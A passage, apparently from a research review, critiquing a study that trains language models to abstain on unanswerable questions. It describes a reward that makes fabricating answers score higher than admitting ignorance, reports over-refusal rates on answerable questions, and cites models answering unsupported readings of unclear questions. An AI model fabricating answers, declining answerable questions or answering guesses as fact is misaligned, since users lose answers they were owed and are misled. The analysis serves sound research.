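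Liang and colleagues write that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the model trained without unanswerable questions was about 10 percentage points more accurate than theirs and almost never declined an answerable question. Restoring abstention reduced performance on answerable questions more here than in Song and colleagues' experiment.

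To discourage over-refusal, the reward gives −1 for "I don't know" on an answerable question but 0 for a wrong answer. A model that can identify a question as answerable but can't solve it therefore scores higher by making up an answer than by saying "I don't know". When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions, up from 20.4%. Penalizing wrong answers more than unnecessary refusals might avoid both fabrication and over-refusal, but they didn't try it.

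When a model explains what is missing, it almost asks a clarifying question, because the user can reply with the missing value. But the tests ended with the model's first reply, so they don't show whether it could solve the problem once it had that value. Liang and colleagues also left out questions whose meaning was unclear, so their model never had to learn to ask questions like "Which team do you mean?"

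Unclear questions may be harder for models than missing facts. In a competition on conversations with supporting documents, *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) found underspecified questions to be the hardest category for every model it tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.32 on underspecified ones. The benchmark's creators had seen the same weakness when their prompts told models to ask for more information. The models tended to pick a plausible reading that the documents didn't support and answer that.
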